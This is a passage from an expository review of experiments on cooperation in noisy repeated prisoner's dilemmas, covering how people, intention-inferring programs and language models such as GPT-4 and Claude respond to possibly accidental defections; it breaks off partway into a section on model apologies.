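Suppose *q* is 4% and a person makes 32 moves, of which one contradicts strategy A and four contradict strategy B. Her moves are then 24³, or nearly 14,000, times more likely under A than under B. The researchers estimated the slip rate and each strategy's share by finding the values that made the whole group's moves most likely. Anyone who used a strategy missing from the list would count towards whichever listed strategies came closest.

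At the low ratio, when players could see intentions, about 20% used *intention-based tit-for-tat*, cooperating unless their partner had intended to defect in the previous round. Another 26% used a harsher strategy, cooperating until either player intended to defect and then defecting for the rest of the game. At the high ratio, more players waited for two or three intended defections in a row before responding.

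Strategies that ignore outcomes made up 77% of the total at the low ratio and 69% at the high one. These figures include the players who always defected or always cooperated, about 20% and 17% of the total, who ignored intentions too. Strategies that respond only to intentions therefore made up a little over half of the total at each ratio. Strategies that respond only to outcomes made up 4% and 13%, and those that respond to both made up 19% at each ratio.

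Rand and colleagues used a simpler measure that doesn't require the list of strategies. They found that when a partner's intended and realised moves had differed in the previous round, players' next moves matched the intended move 82% of the time. This is weaker evidence that players respond to intentions than it seems, because someone who always cooperates also matches the intention after every accidental defection. Accidental defections outnumber accidental cooperations when most people mean to cooperate. At the high ratio, a player who always cooperated would match about three quarters of the intentions, even if they ignored what their partner intended.

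Cooperation rates after each kind of move are better evidence. At the low ratio, the researchers' regression implies that people cooperated 92% of the time after a partner meant to cooperate and did, and 78% of the time after an accidental defection. A player who cared only about outcomes would have treated an accidental defection like any other defection. At the high ratio, people cooperated only a little more often after an accidental cooperation (36%) than after an intended defection that took effect (28%).

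Seeing intentions also led players to use simpler strategies. Among the strategies that cooperate at least some of the time, 74% at the low ratio and 81% at the high one depended on nothing earlier than the previous round. When players could not see intentions, the figure was 43% at both ratios, probably because they needed a longer record to judge whether a defection had been deliberate.

### Punitive and tolerant players

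Players who considered both intentions and outcomes were either *punitive*, counting both kinds of accident as defection, or *tolerant*, counting both as cooperation. The table adds these two patterns to the rules for the four cases.

| Rule | CC | CD (accidental defection) | DC (accidental cooperation) | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-move imitator | C | D | C | D |
| Outcome-based reciprocator | C | D | C | D |
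| Intention-based reciprocator | C | C | D | D |
| Punitive | C | D | D | D |
| Tolerant | C | C | C | D |

For the punitive pattern, the table shows which moves count against the partner, but not necessarily how the player responds to a single accident. The punitive strategy that Rand and colleagues estimated punishes for two rounds, but only after two bad rounds in a row, so one accidental defection after a run of good rounds would not trigger it. The tolerant strategy responds only to the last round, as the table shows.

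The punitive strategy had an estimated share of 15% at the low ratio and none at the high one, while the tolerant strategy's share was 4% at the low ratio and 19% at the high one. The researchers find tolerance fairly easy to explain. When cooperation is worth a lot, a player has good reason to respond to a partner's accidental cooperation by showing that she is willing to cooperate.

The researchers offer two explanations for the punitive pattern. A player who dislikes earning less than her partner might punish an accidental defection even if this endangers their cooperation, and she would have less to lose when cooperation is worth little. Alternatively, she might defect out of self-interest, without resenting the accident. At the low ratio, cooperation is only just attractive enough to risk, so she may worry that her partner now expects retaliation and will defect first. The researchers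 see no way to decide between these explanations with their data.

Each share corresponds to only seven or eight people. The evidence for tolerance is the weaker of the two, because the difference between 36% and 28% was not statistically significant and, at an error rate of 1/8, the 36% is based on roughly 37 accidental cooperations. But at the low ratio, the difference between 92% and 78% was highly significant, so outcomes clearly had some effect on how people treated a well-meaning partner.

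Inexperience doesn't seem to explain that effect. In the first four games, strategies that respond to both intentions and outcomes had a share of 9% at the low ratio and 4% at the high one. By the last four games, both shares had risen to 19%.

### Random payoffs instead of reversed moves

Chance can also separate a partner's intention from a player's payoff without altering any move. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) had 198 people play 20 prisoner's dilemma games of exactly ten rounds, each game with a different partner. When both players cooperated, each earned 10.5 cents if payoffs were fixed, or had a separate 10.5% chance of winning $1 if payoffs were random. The average payoff was the same, and players always saw what their partner had chosen.

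Cooperation in the opening round rose from 61% in the first game to 93% in the last when payoffs were fixed, but only from 40% to 48% when they were random, a change that could have been due to chance. A control group with fixed payoffs also saw the results of lotteries that did not affect their pay, and they learned to cooperate as well as the group that saw no lotteries. Cooperation therefore suffered because the payoffs were random, not because players were distracted by extra information.

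The table shows how often players with random payoffs cooperated in the next round.

| Previous round | After winning the lottery | After losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 83% | 68% |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 57% | 34% |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 29% | 32% |
| Both defected | 9% | 16% |

In every row, winning made players more likely to repeat their own last move. Bereby-Meyer and Roth explain their results by this kind of learning, in which people repeat what has recently paid off. A player can learn this way without forming any view of her partner. Outcome-based reciprocity could also explain the first row, where players whose partner had cooperated became less cooperative after a chance loss. But it doesn't fit the last two rows, because a player who rewards her partner for a good payoff should cooperate more after winning, and players who had defected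 cooperated slightly less.

They also ran a version in which players changed partners after every round, a setting in which people learn to defect. Cooperation fell to about 10% within 20 rounds with fixed payoffs, but took about 180 rounds to fall that far with random payoffs. If bad luck made people less willing to cooperate, cooperation should have fallen faster with random payoffs, so slow learning is the better explanation.

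Rand and colleagues found no such slowdown in their own experiment. When intentions were visible, opening-round cooperation rose as quickly with errors as without them. They suspected that the description of chance mattered, and tested this by asking 96 people online to judge a player who had chosen to cooperate but whose partner received the result of a defection. One group read that the computer sometimes changes a player's choice, and the other that each option is a lottery between the two results. The odds were the same, but the first group rated the bad result as less intentional (2.27 compared with 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 7).

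The difference in wording may therefore affect how much people blame a partner for bad luck. But these people rated a description and did not play the game, so the test can't show that wording caused the difference in learning. Another difference between the two experiments is that a reversed move changes both players' payoffs, while each player in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's experiment had her own lottery.

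### Why a selfish player may follow intentions

A player who cares only about her own points can have good reason to answer C, C, D, D. She does, for example, at the low ratio if her partner follows the harsh rule of cooperating until either player intends to defect and defecting from then on. While both intend to cooperate, she earns an average of 0.875 points per round, allowing for errors. If she intends to defect, she earns 2.375 in that round, a gain of 1.5. From the next round on, both players intend to defect and she earns 0.125, so she loses 0.75 in every later round. On average seven more rounds follow, so her later losses total 5.25 points.

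An accidental defection by the partner does not change these numbers, because he still intends to cooperate and the chance of another error is still 1/8. Punishing the accident would still gain the player 1.5 points and lose her 5.25. If the partner intended to defect and cooperated by accident, he will try to defect in every remaining round. Cooperating with him would lose her 1.5 points per round and gain her nothing later. She therefore does best to forgive the accidental defection and punish the attempted one, and her reasoning involves neither gratitude nor resentment.

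Whether a player does better by responding to intentions or to outcomes depends on what she expects of her partner. Rand and colleagues note that a player who believes other people respond to outcomes may do best to respond to outcomes herself. Following outcomes is then just as ambiguous as following intentions.

By their estimates, intention-based tit-for-tat would earn 5.5 points per game at the low ratio against the mix of strategies in the experiment, compared with 4.6 for ordinary tit-for-tat. At the high ratio, it would earn 37.7, compared with 33.6. A player using ordinary tit-for-tat answers an accidental defection with a deliberate one, which gives a partner who can see intentions a reason to retaliate. The punitive strategy would earn 5.2 at the low ratio and the tolerant one 37.5 at the high ratio, and neither score is reliably lower than the best at that ratio. Most players who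 responded to their partner therefore gave up few or no points by doing so, and we can't tell from their choices whether they would have given up points to reward a good intention.

The incentives also complicate the comparison of cooperation rates. At the low ratio with hidden intentions, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. Showing intentions makes cooperation an equilibrium too. One might therefore expect a rise like the one from 32% to 60% even if the players were selfish and understood the game, though the rise doesn't prove that they were selfish.

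Other evidence on motives mostly points towards self-interest. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) studied 278 people who had played without seeing what their partner intended, including everyone in the hidden conditions above. After the repeated games, each person could share $6 with a stranger. People who gave something had cooperated more often when the ratio was 1.5, but there was no significant relationship at higher ratios, where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Most participants also rated their own long-term earnings as a more important reason for cooperating than helping the partner or doing what was right.

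Inequality aversion did not explain their play any better. Dreber and colleagues applied Fehr and Schmidt's formula with an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. For the higher ratios, it favoured a strategy that defects first and then plays tit-for-tat, which few people used. But neither test measures intention-based reciprocity directly. A person may keep all $6 from a stranger who did nothing for her and still want to repay someone who tried to help.

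Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, reached a similar conclusion using a different repeated game, in which being generous means accepting a loss. They found that players' sacrifices were broadly consistent with selfish, forward-looking play, although past kindness also had a subtler influence.

In the last of Bereby-Meyer and Roth's fixed ten-round games, cooperation fell from 93% in the first round to 7% in the tenth. Either selfish players or sincere reciprocators could have produced this drop. Selfish players had no reason to cooperate in the tenth round, because doing so could not earn them anything later. But the players moved at the same time, so a sincere reciprocator who expected her partner to defect at the end would have defected too.

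A one-shot test with accidents removes this difficulty because the responder already knows what her partner did and will not deal with that partner again. The workers in Charness and Levine's wage experiment who spent $1 to reward a high wage despite bad luck could not have been hoping for a better wage next time, as they might have been in a repeated game.

In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) had participants play a trust game twice. One group knew about the second meeting in advance, and the other did not. Players who didn't know about it had no reason to build a reputation in the first meeting, so any reciprocity they showed then must have had another source.

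That source could still be habit. Like Martin and Cushman, Rand and colleagues suspect that people bring habits from longer relationships into one-shot games. *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (2018) reports experimental evidence for such habits. The second player in a prisoner's dilemma could respond to the first player's move, and the pair had a 50% chance of playing once more. If the first player cooperated, the second earned 37 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. Even if cooperating guaranteed her 50 points in a second round and defecting only 25, she would average 62 points by cooperating first and 62.5 by defecting throughout.

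Defecting was always the better choice for the second player, whatever she believed about her partner. Yet after 10 or more practice games, 19% of second players chose to return cooperation in the first round and defect in the second, and another 14% chose to return it in both. When the reward for mutual cooperation was only 30 points, the share who returned it only in the first round fell to 6%, while the share who returned it in both stayed at 14%. Those who returned cooperation only in the first round lost money by doing so, even though stopping once there was no future looked like careful strategy. A one-shot test can rule out a calculation about future earnings, but people may still be following a habit they formed where such calculations made sense.

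## Repeated games in which intent must be inferred from noisy moves

Players in repeated games usually see only their partner's realised move and have to guess the intention behind it. When a computer truthfully reported every intention, players could tell which defections were accidents, and most players forgave them. Tit-for-tat responds only to the partner's last move, so when both players use it, a single error can disrupt cooperation long afterwards.

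### How one error spreads

Suppose that A and B both play tit-for-tat and that an error reverses A's move in round 2. The table shows their realised moves.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both start by cooperating |
| 2 | D | C | A meant to cooperate, but an error changed the move |
| 3 | C | D | B repeats A's defection, and A repeats B's cooperation |
| 4 | D | C | A repeats B's defection, and B repeats A's cooperation |
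| 5 | C | D | The same as round 3 |

The defection in round 2 was an accident, but every later one is deliberate, and the two players take turns defecting until another error occurs. In round 6, A is due to defect and B to cooperate. If an error makes A cooperate instead, both players have cooperated, and they keep cooperating. If an error makes B defect instead, both have defected, and they keep defecting until a third error restarts the alternation.

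At an error rate of 1/8, mutual cooperation lasts a little over four rounds on average before an error breaks it, and a spell of alternation lasts between four and five. Rarer errors make every phase longer, but however rare they are, in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player then averages 2.25 points per round instead of 3.

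Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors lowered people's cooperation with a partner that played strict tit-for-tat, which makes no allowance for errors.

### Rules that stop the retaliation

*Generous tit-for-tat* cooperates after the partner cooperates, and sometimes after the partner defects. If it forgives a third of defections, the alternation in the table ends after three rounds on average, because in each round the player due to retaliate has a one-in-three chance of cooperating instead. But a partner who always defects also gets cooperation a third of the time.

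A *lenient* strategy retaliates only after more than one defection. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds, so a single accidental defection does not trigger retaliation. A partner can exploit tit-for-two-tats by alternating between defection and cooperation, which the strategy never punishes.

*Contrite tit-for-tat* relies on a player's knowledge of its own errors. In the table, A knows that its defection in round 2 was an accident, so it cooperates in round 3 while B retaliates, and cooperates again in round 4. B also cooperates in round 4 because it saw A cooperate in round 3. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have adapted.

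Another rule, called Pavlov or *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If both players use this rule and A defects by accident, A earns 5 points and defects again, while B earns nothing and switches to defection. Both then earn only 1 point, so they return to cooperation.

None of these rules estimates what the partner meant. Generous tit-for-tat forgives deliberate and accidental defections equally often, and Pavlov responds only to payoffs. An agent that forgives a defection may therefore not have recognised it as an accident.

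### Estimating whether a defection was an accident

Let *p* be the probability that the partner intends to cooperate in a given round, as the player judges it beforehand, and *e* the probability of an error. The partner then defects by accident with probability *pe*. A deliberate defection takes effect with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), since an error may undo it. The chance that a realised defection was accidental is therefore

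pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

| Probability that the partner intends to cooperate | Chance that a defection was accidental, errors 1 in 8 | Errors 1 in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 37.5% |
| 0.95 | 73% | 56% |

A harmful move is more likely to be accidental than deliberate only if *p*, the player's prior confidence in the partner's good intentions, is greater than 1 − *e*, where *e* is the error rate. The confidence required rises as errors become rarer, from more than 87.5% at an error rate of 1/8 to more than 93.75% at 1/16.

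The partner's record affects the answer through *p*. Suppose the partner either always means to cooperate or always means to defect, and the error rate is 1/8. Each realised defection divides the odds that the partner means to cooperate by 7, and each realised cooperation multiplies them by 7. A player who starts with odds of 9 to 1 has odds of 9 to 7 after one defection and 9 to 49 (a probability of about 16%) after two in a row. She should overlook the first defection but not the second, which is roughly what tit-for-two-tats does.

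Accidental cooperation is much harder to detect in a trusted partner. When *p* is 0.9, only 1.6% of realised cooperations are failed defections, so a player who cannot see intentions will rarely suspect that a generally cooperative partner has just tried to defect.

The formula also suggests that, when intentions are hidden, varying the error rate can test for intention-based responses. A player who copies the partner's last move, or who responds only to her own latest payoff, answers a defection the same way whatever the error rate. A player who infers intentions should be more forgiving when errors are common, if her trust in the partner stays the same. Self-interest could also explain greater forgiveness, because the error rate changes what a selfish player can expect to earn by retaliating or forgiving.

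### How people respond when errors are possible

The hidden-intention results in the previous section come from Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. The 384 participants, also at Harvard, learned when an error had changed their own move but not when one had changed their partner's. The researchers varied the benefit-to-cost ratio and, at the highest ratio, the error rate.

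They measured two kinds of restraint. *Leniency* is how often a player kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, when both had cooperated until then. *Forgiveness* is how often a player who had started to punish a partner went back to cooperating. The table covers each person's last four games.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
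| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The paper gives two figures for leniency at the lowest ratio, but either is far below the figures at the higher ratios.

At a ratio of 4, people were more lenient and more forgiving when errors were possible, although the difference in leniency between error rates of 0 and 1/8 was only marginally significant (p = 0.052). In a questionnaire, many participants wrote that they assumed a partner's first defection was an error and switched to defection only after two or three.

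People's strategies fit that description. Lenient strategies had an estimated share of 57% in the games with errors, compared with 13% in the games without errors, which included data from two earlier studies. When Fudenberg and colleagues allowed for strategies that forgive at random, most of the leniency still appeared to come from people who looked back over several rounds. This suggests that people were weighing the partner's record, as the formula requires, though someone who waits for two defections would look the same.

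Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised to find slightly more restraint at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, and left the question open. The inference formula offers a possible explanation, assuming that first-round cooperation rates reflect intentions and that partners do not change their minds. In the first round, 87% of players cooperated at the lower error rate and 76% at the higher one. A first-round defection therefore had about a 31% chance of being accidental in both conditions. If the partner cooperated in the first round and defected in the second, the two observations cancel out, which leaves an 87% chance that the defection was accidental at the lower error rate and a 76% chance at the higher one. Such a partner was more likely to be well-meaning at the lower error rate because fewer players in that condition meant to defect.

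However, belief in accidents cannot fully explain leniency, because people still overlooked 42% of first defections in games without errors, where every defection is deliberate. Some may have cooperated regardless of what their partner did, and others may have hoped to get the partner to cooperate again.

At each ratio of 2 or more, the highest-scoring strategy that people used was lenient. At a ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points per game against the mix of strategies in the experiment, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for constant defection. At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection did best, so people were lenient mainly where it was in their interest.

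The main results have held up. Arechar and colleagues describe a 2016 replication with students at Caltech as nearly exact. In their own experiment in Nottingham, though, people playing the same game at a ratio of 2 cooperated 33% of the time, compared with 49% at Harvard. They suspect that differences in the participants or in the lengths of the games explain the gap.

### Announcing what one meant to do

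Arechar and colleagues tested whether it helps players to receive messages from their partners rather than rely on moves alone. Their 312 participants played with an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit-to-cost ratio of either 1.5 or 2. In half of the sessions, each player sent a message with her move, either "I chose A" or "I chose B", and could lie. Errors could change the move but not the message, and the partner saw the message and the realised move together.

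| Intended cooperation | Ratio 1.5, no messages | Ratio 1.5, messages | Ratio 2, no messages | Ratio 2, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 39% | 28% | 47% | 60% |
| All rounds | 25% | 21% | 33% | 44% |

Messages clearly increased cooperation at the higher ratio. At the lower ratio, the drop in cooperation was marginally significant in the first round, and the drop over all rounds could easily have been chance.

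Messages matched the intended move 68% of the time at the lower ratio and 78% at the higher one. In almost every lie, a player who had meant to defect claimed to have meant to cooperate. Players who meant to defect admitted it about 60% of the time at both ratios, but less than half the time when it was their first defection of the game. They became more honest as a game went on, especially after a partner had admitted to defecting. By then a lie may no longer have fooled the partner, or the player may have wanted the partner to recognise the defection as a punishment.

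These rates determine how much a player should believe a partner who defects and claims to have meant well. Only 8% of such defections were accidents at the lower ratio, and 24% were at the higher ratio. If the player ignores the message, the formula puts the chance of an accident at about 4% and 10%, given how often players meant to cooperate. Defections with this excuse were therefore about twice as likely to be accidents, but the excuse was still false most of the time.

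People believed these claims to some extent, depending on what the partner had done before. The table shows how often players cooperated after two rounds of each kind.

| Partner's last two rounds | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected and claimed to have meant to cooperate | 31% | 52% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 14% | 29% |
| Defected twice and claimed both times to have meant to cooperate | 7% | 16% |

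In the first two rows, the partner has made the same two moves and only the latest message differs, so players who looked only at outcomes would have responded the same way in both. Players gave much less weight to a second excuse than to a first. When a partner's message and move differed, players' next moves matched the message 34% of the time and the move 66%. In the experiment where the computer reported intentions truthfully, players' next moves matched the intention 82% of the time.

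An earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016), also reports what players said they paid attention to. Most said they looked mainly at moves when the ratio was 1.5, and at moves and messages equally when it was 2.

The researchers tentatively suggest that messages affect cooperation differently at the two ratios because they help only if players already have a selfish reason to cooperate. At a ratio of 2, two players who cooperate conditionally do well, but a player who starts by cooperating loses too much if her partner always defects. Mostly honest messages reduce that risk because they make her less likely to stop cooperating over an accident. At a ratio of 1.5, no reasonably simple strategy can sustain cooperation when intentions are hidden, so players have little reason to cooperate and their claims to have done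 so are hard to believe.

Players' earnings fit this account. At the lower ratio, those who usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.43 points per round, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. At the higher ratio, those who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the rest. If players at the lower ratio had always told the truth and believed each other, they would in effect have been playing the game with visible intentions, in which people cooperated 60% of the time at the same ratio.

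### Programs that infer intentions

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* builds agents that carry out this inference in every round. The agents are purpose-built programs, not language models. Each agent treats both players' intended moves as hidden and the realised moves as evidence about them, and it updates its beliefs using the known error rate and the formula above. It uses these beliefs to keep count of how its partner tends to respond to each combination of intended moves. It then plans a few rounds ahead, choosing moves partly for the points they should earn and partly for the information they will provide about the partner.

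The researchers compared these agents with others that plan and learn the same way but treat every realised move as intended. They ran each condition 30 times, using the standard payoffs and 5,000 rounds per game.

The paper reports that agents that infer intentions consistently do better against tit-for-tat than agents that don't, until errors become so common that the two kinds perform alike. The advantage may be modest. In shorter runs that the researchers used to choose the agents' settings, with a 10% error rate, the agents that inferred intentions achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in 63% of rounds and the others in 57%, but both averaged 2.57 points. The comparison is also uneven, because only the agents that inferred intentions knew the error rate.

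When two agents that inferred intentions played each other, cooperation collapsed as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%. In the table, *p* is each agent's estimate, at round 500, of how likely its partner was to keep cooperating after both had meant to cooperate.

| Error rate | Learned *p* | *p* needed to forgive one defection | Chance that a defection was accidental | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
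| 5% | 0.954 | 0.95 | 52% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.90 | 52% | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.85 | 36% | 25% |

At the two lower error rates, the agents trusted each other just enough to treat a single defection as an accident, but at 15% they no longer did. An agent that saw an accidental defection concluded that its partner had turned hostile, so it began to defect on purpose. The partner correctly inferred that this was deliberate and defected in return. Both agents then recorded real hostility, which lowered *p* further and made them even less forgiving. Tit-for-tat doesn't learn, so an agent's mistaken retaliation cannot make the strategy permanently more suspicious.

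The one-round threshold is only part of the explanation, because the agents planned five rounds ahead and could weigh several moves together. The researchers calculated that an agent at the 15% error rate could still attribute up to two defections in five rounds to accidents. A partner who meant to cooperate throughout would stay within that limit 97% of the time, and one who meant to defect throughout only 3% of the time, so the agents could still tell the two apart. But the chance that a partner would intend to cooperate for five rounds in a row, which is *p* to the fifth power, fell from 79% at the lowest error rate to 61% and then to 26%. These figures are close to the actual cooperation rates, though the researchers caution that three data points are too few to show whether the match is more than a coincidence.

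Mutual cooperation declined more gradually among agents that responded only to the moves themselves. In the shorter runs, it was 64%, 57% and 46% at the same three error rates. Inferring intentions thus increased cooperation when errors were rare and reduced it when they were common.

The collapse also depended on how the agents learned. In the shorter runs at an error rate of 10%, agents that revised their view of the partner every 50 rounds cooperated 74% of the time, while those that revised it every 5 rounds cooperated 17% of the time. With frequent revision, a few accidents close together can change an agent's view of its partner. Initial expectations mattered even more at the highest error rate. In a separate set of runs with 15% errors, agents that began by expecting their partner to reciprocate cooperated 71% of the time, compared with 26% for those that began with no particular expectation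 and 14% for those that began by expecting defection.

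## How language models react to defections that may be mistakes

Whether a language model treats a defection as a possible accident depends on its prompt and on tendencies it acquired in training, whereas a program built to infer intentions can apply its inference formula to every move. The earliest evidence comes from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

### GPT-4 and a partner that defected once

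Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the remaining nine. The prompt gave no reason for the partner's defection.

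The researchers then told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, an idea they took from Fudenberg and colleagues' work on people. This time GPT-4 began cooperating again in round 3. The researchers suggest that a player who knows its partner can make mistakes can interpret a single defection as a mistake and forgive it.

The timing doesn't quite fit that explanation, because if GPT-4 had taken the first defection for an error, it would have had no reason to retaliate in round 2. With the added sentence, GPT-4 no longer played as if it never forgave, but it cooperated in round 1, defected in round 2 and cooperated in round 3, which is exactly what tit-for-tat does against this partner by copying its last move.

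The sentence about mistakes clearly changed GPT-4's play, but the experiment can't establish why. The experiment didn't give GPT-4 an error rate, so we can't check whether GPT-4 forgave more readily when errors were more common. It also never told GPT-4 what the partner had meant to do. Most importantly, no condition included the same sentence and then told GPT-4 that the defection was deliberate. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that GPT-4 read the sentence as a hint to be lenient.

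Self-interest is a possible explanation for the first result too. GPT-4 earned 90 points by never forgiving, but would have earned only 72 by returning to cooperation in round 2. When the researchers told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the maximum of 95. Yet it never defected against a program that always cooperated, although this would have raised its score from 80 to 100. GPT-4 apparently exploited a partner only after that partner had defected, or when it had been told in advance that the partner would not retaliate.

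In the version published in 2025, Akata and colleagues added Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, but neither offers much of a comparison, because Llama 2 never defected against anyone and Claude 2 defected in at least 80% of rounds against every partner. The researchers also varied the labels, the currency and the cover story. GPT-4 and the program that defected once both cooperated in at most 10% of rounds with most combinations of label and currency, but not with two combinations that used coins.

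The published version also includes 195 human players. The researchers had GPT-4 predict each person's move before choosing its own, which slightly increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But GPT-4 had not read about mistakes before these games, so the evidence on mistakes still comes from games against one program. The researchers also set GPT-4 to give its most likely answer every time, so repeating the same game would have added little.

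### Forgiveness without an excuse

To measure how much an excuse matters, an experimenter needs to know how often a model forgives without one. Pal and colleagues' prompt stated that the other agent "chose" its move, so any defection reads as deliberate. After a round in which only the partner defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 trials each, while Llama 3.3 cooperated in 13 of its 50. Because Llama forgave about a quarter of deliberate defections, forgiving accidental ones equally often would not be evidence that it makes allowances for accidents.

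When the prompt described two earlier rounds, GPT-5 would cooperate with a partner that had just exploited it if GPT-5 had exploited that partner the round before. It may have accepted the defection as fair retaliation, which would mean it was responding to the reason for the move. But each player had by then exploited the other once, so their points were level, and an agent that punishes only when it is behind would have had no reason to punish. Claude Sonnet 4 was less forgiving and defected if its partner had exploited it two rounds earlier, even when both had cooperated since.

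Llama stopped being lenient when the prompt stated the probability that the game would end after each round, even when that probability was only 1%. This information had nothing to do with the partner's intentions, so a sentence about mistakes might also change a model's play for reasons unrelated to mistakes. This is another reason to interpret GPT-4's return to cooperation cautiously.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and standard programs such as tit-for-tat. The models saw their partner's moves but no explanation for them. The table shows how often each model cooperated again in the round after it had cooperated and its partner had defected.

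| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of ending after each round | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| 10%, mostly against other language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini learned to forgive the random player's defections, but each model had only the history of its current match, so it could not learn from earlier ones. A different mix of opponents could have changed the rates by itself, since a model may forgive a usually cooperative partner more readily than a hostile one. The random player's defections are also not accidents, because it has no intention to cooperate.

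The models had to explain each move before making it, producing nearly 32,000 explanations. Two other language models read a tenth of these and judged whether each contained a hypothesis about the opponent. Gemini's explanations contained one 78.5% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 70.2% after it had defected. For the OpenAI models, the figures were 87.1% and 84.6%. Payne and Alloui-Cros had expected the opposite, because people who feel betrayed tend to wonder what the other person meant.

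They describe the drop as larger for OpenAI, but their figures show a larger one for Gemini, and OpenAI's drop could easily be due to chance. Part of Gemini's drop may come from a tournament in which each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Gemini defected almost constantly in that tournament and discussed its opponent in only 30% of the explanations the judges read. The judges also disagreed about what counted as a hypothesis. One accepted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves, such as "they defected, so I will defect", which involves no thought about intentions.

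After its opponent had exploited it, Claude 3 Haiku wrote in one explanation that defecting was the opponent's best strategy. It cooperated anyway, saying that this might lead to a longer cooperative relationship and a higher score. If the explanation reflects how Claude reached its decision, it considered the defection deliberate and forgave it for the sake of future points.

### Strategies for matches with real errors

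Most of these partners followed a script, so none of their defections was an execution error. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) included real errors in the matches they ran for *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe complete strategies in words, rather than choose one move at a time, and GPT-4o then turned these strategies into code. Each model wrote 25 cooperative, 25 neutral and 25 aggressive strategies for each of three kinds of prompt. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds, either without errors or with a 10% chance that each player's move would flip.

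The table shows the average points per round when cooperative strategies from the same model played each other, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, no errors | GPT-4o, errors | Claude, no errors | Claude, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Rules, then self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Realistic story, then rules | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

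At this error rate, two players who always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 points, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 in the long run. GPT-4o's strategies scored above 2.25 with every prompt, so they must have recovered from many errors. Claude's strategies scored below it with the first two prompts. Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. This may have lowered their scores, because a strategy that reacts to a gap in points can punish an accident as readily as a deliberate defection.

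Claude's strategies coped much better with errors when the prompt first presented the dilemma as a realistic situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols. Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude was better at allowing for accidents in a realistic setting. But general leniency would have the same effect, because the code receives only the history of moves.

The researchers also simulated populations in which higher-scoring players gradually replaced lower-scoring ones. When the three attitudes started out equally common, errors made aggressive strategies more likely to take over. Among Claude's self-criticised strategies, this happened in 37% of runs with errors, up from 16% without them. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make aggression harder to recognise, because a defection no longer proves bad intent. But 37% is close to the one third expected by chance, and all three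 attitudes earned similar scores in these matches. Errors seem to have removed the disadvantage of being aggressive without making aggression an advantage.

### Apologies and repayments

A partner that can send messages can explain a defection or express regret for it. In Arechar and colleagues' experiment, people could claim that they had meant to cooperate. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) let language models apologise. Two copies of the same model played each other. The prompt described the last round to each copy, for example that it had chosen Option A and its opponent Option B. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move.

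The prompt described every defection as a choice, so these apologies could express regret or promise better behaviour but could not truthfully claim the defection was an accident. The table covers rounds in which one player had defected against a cooperator. It combines trials with and without information about an earlier round.

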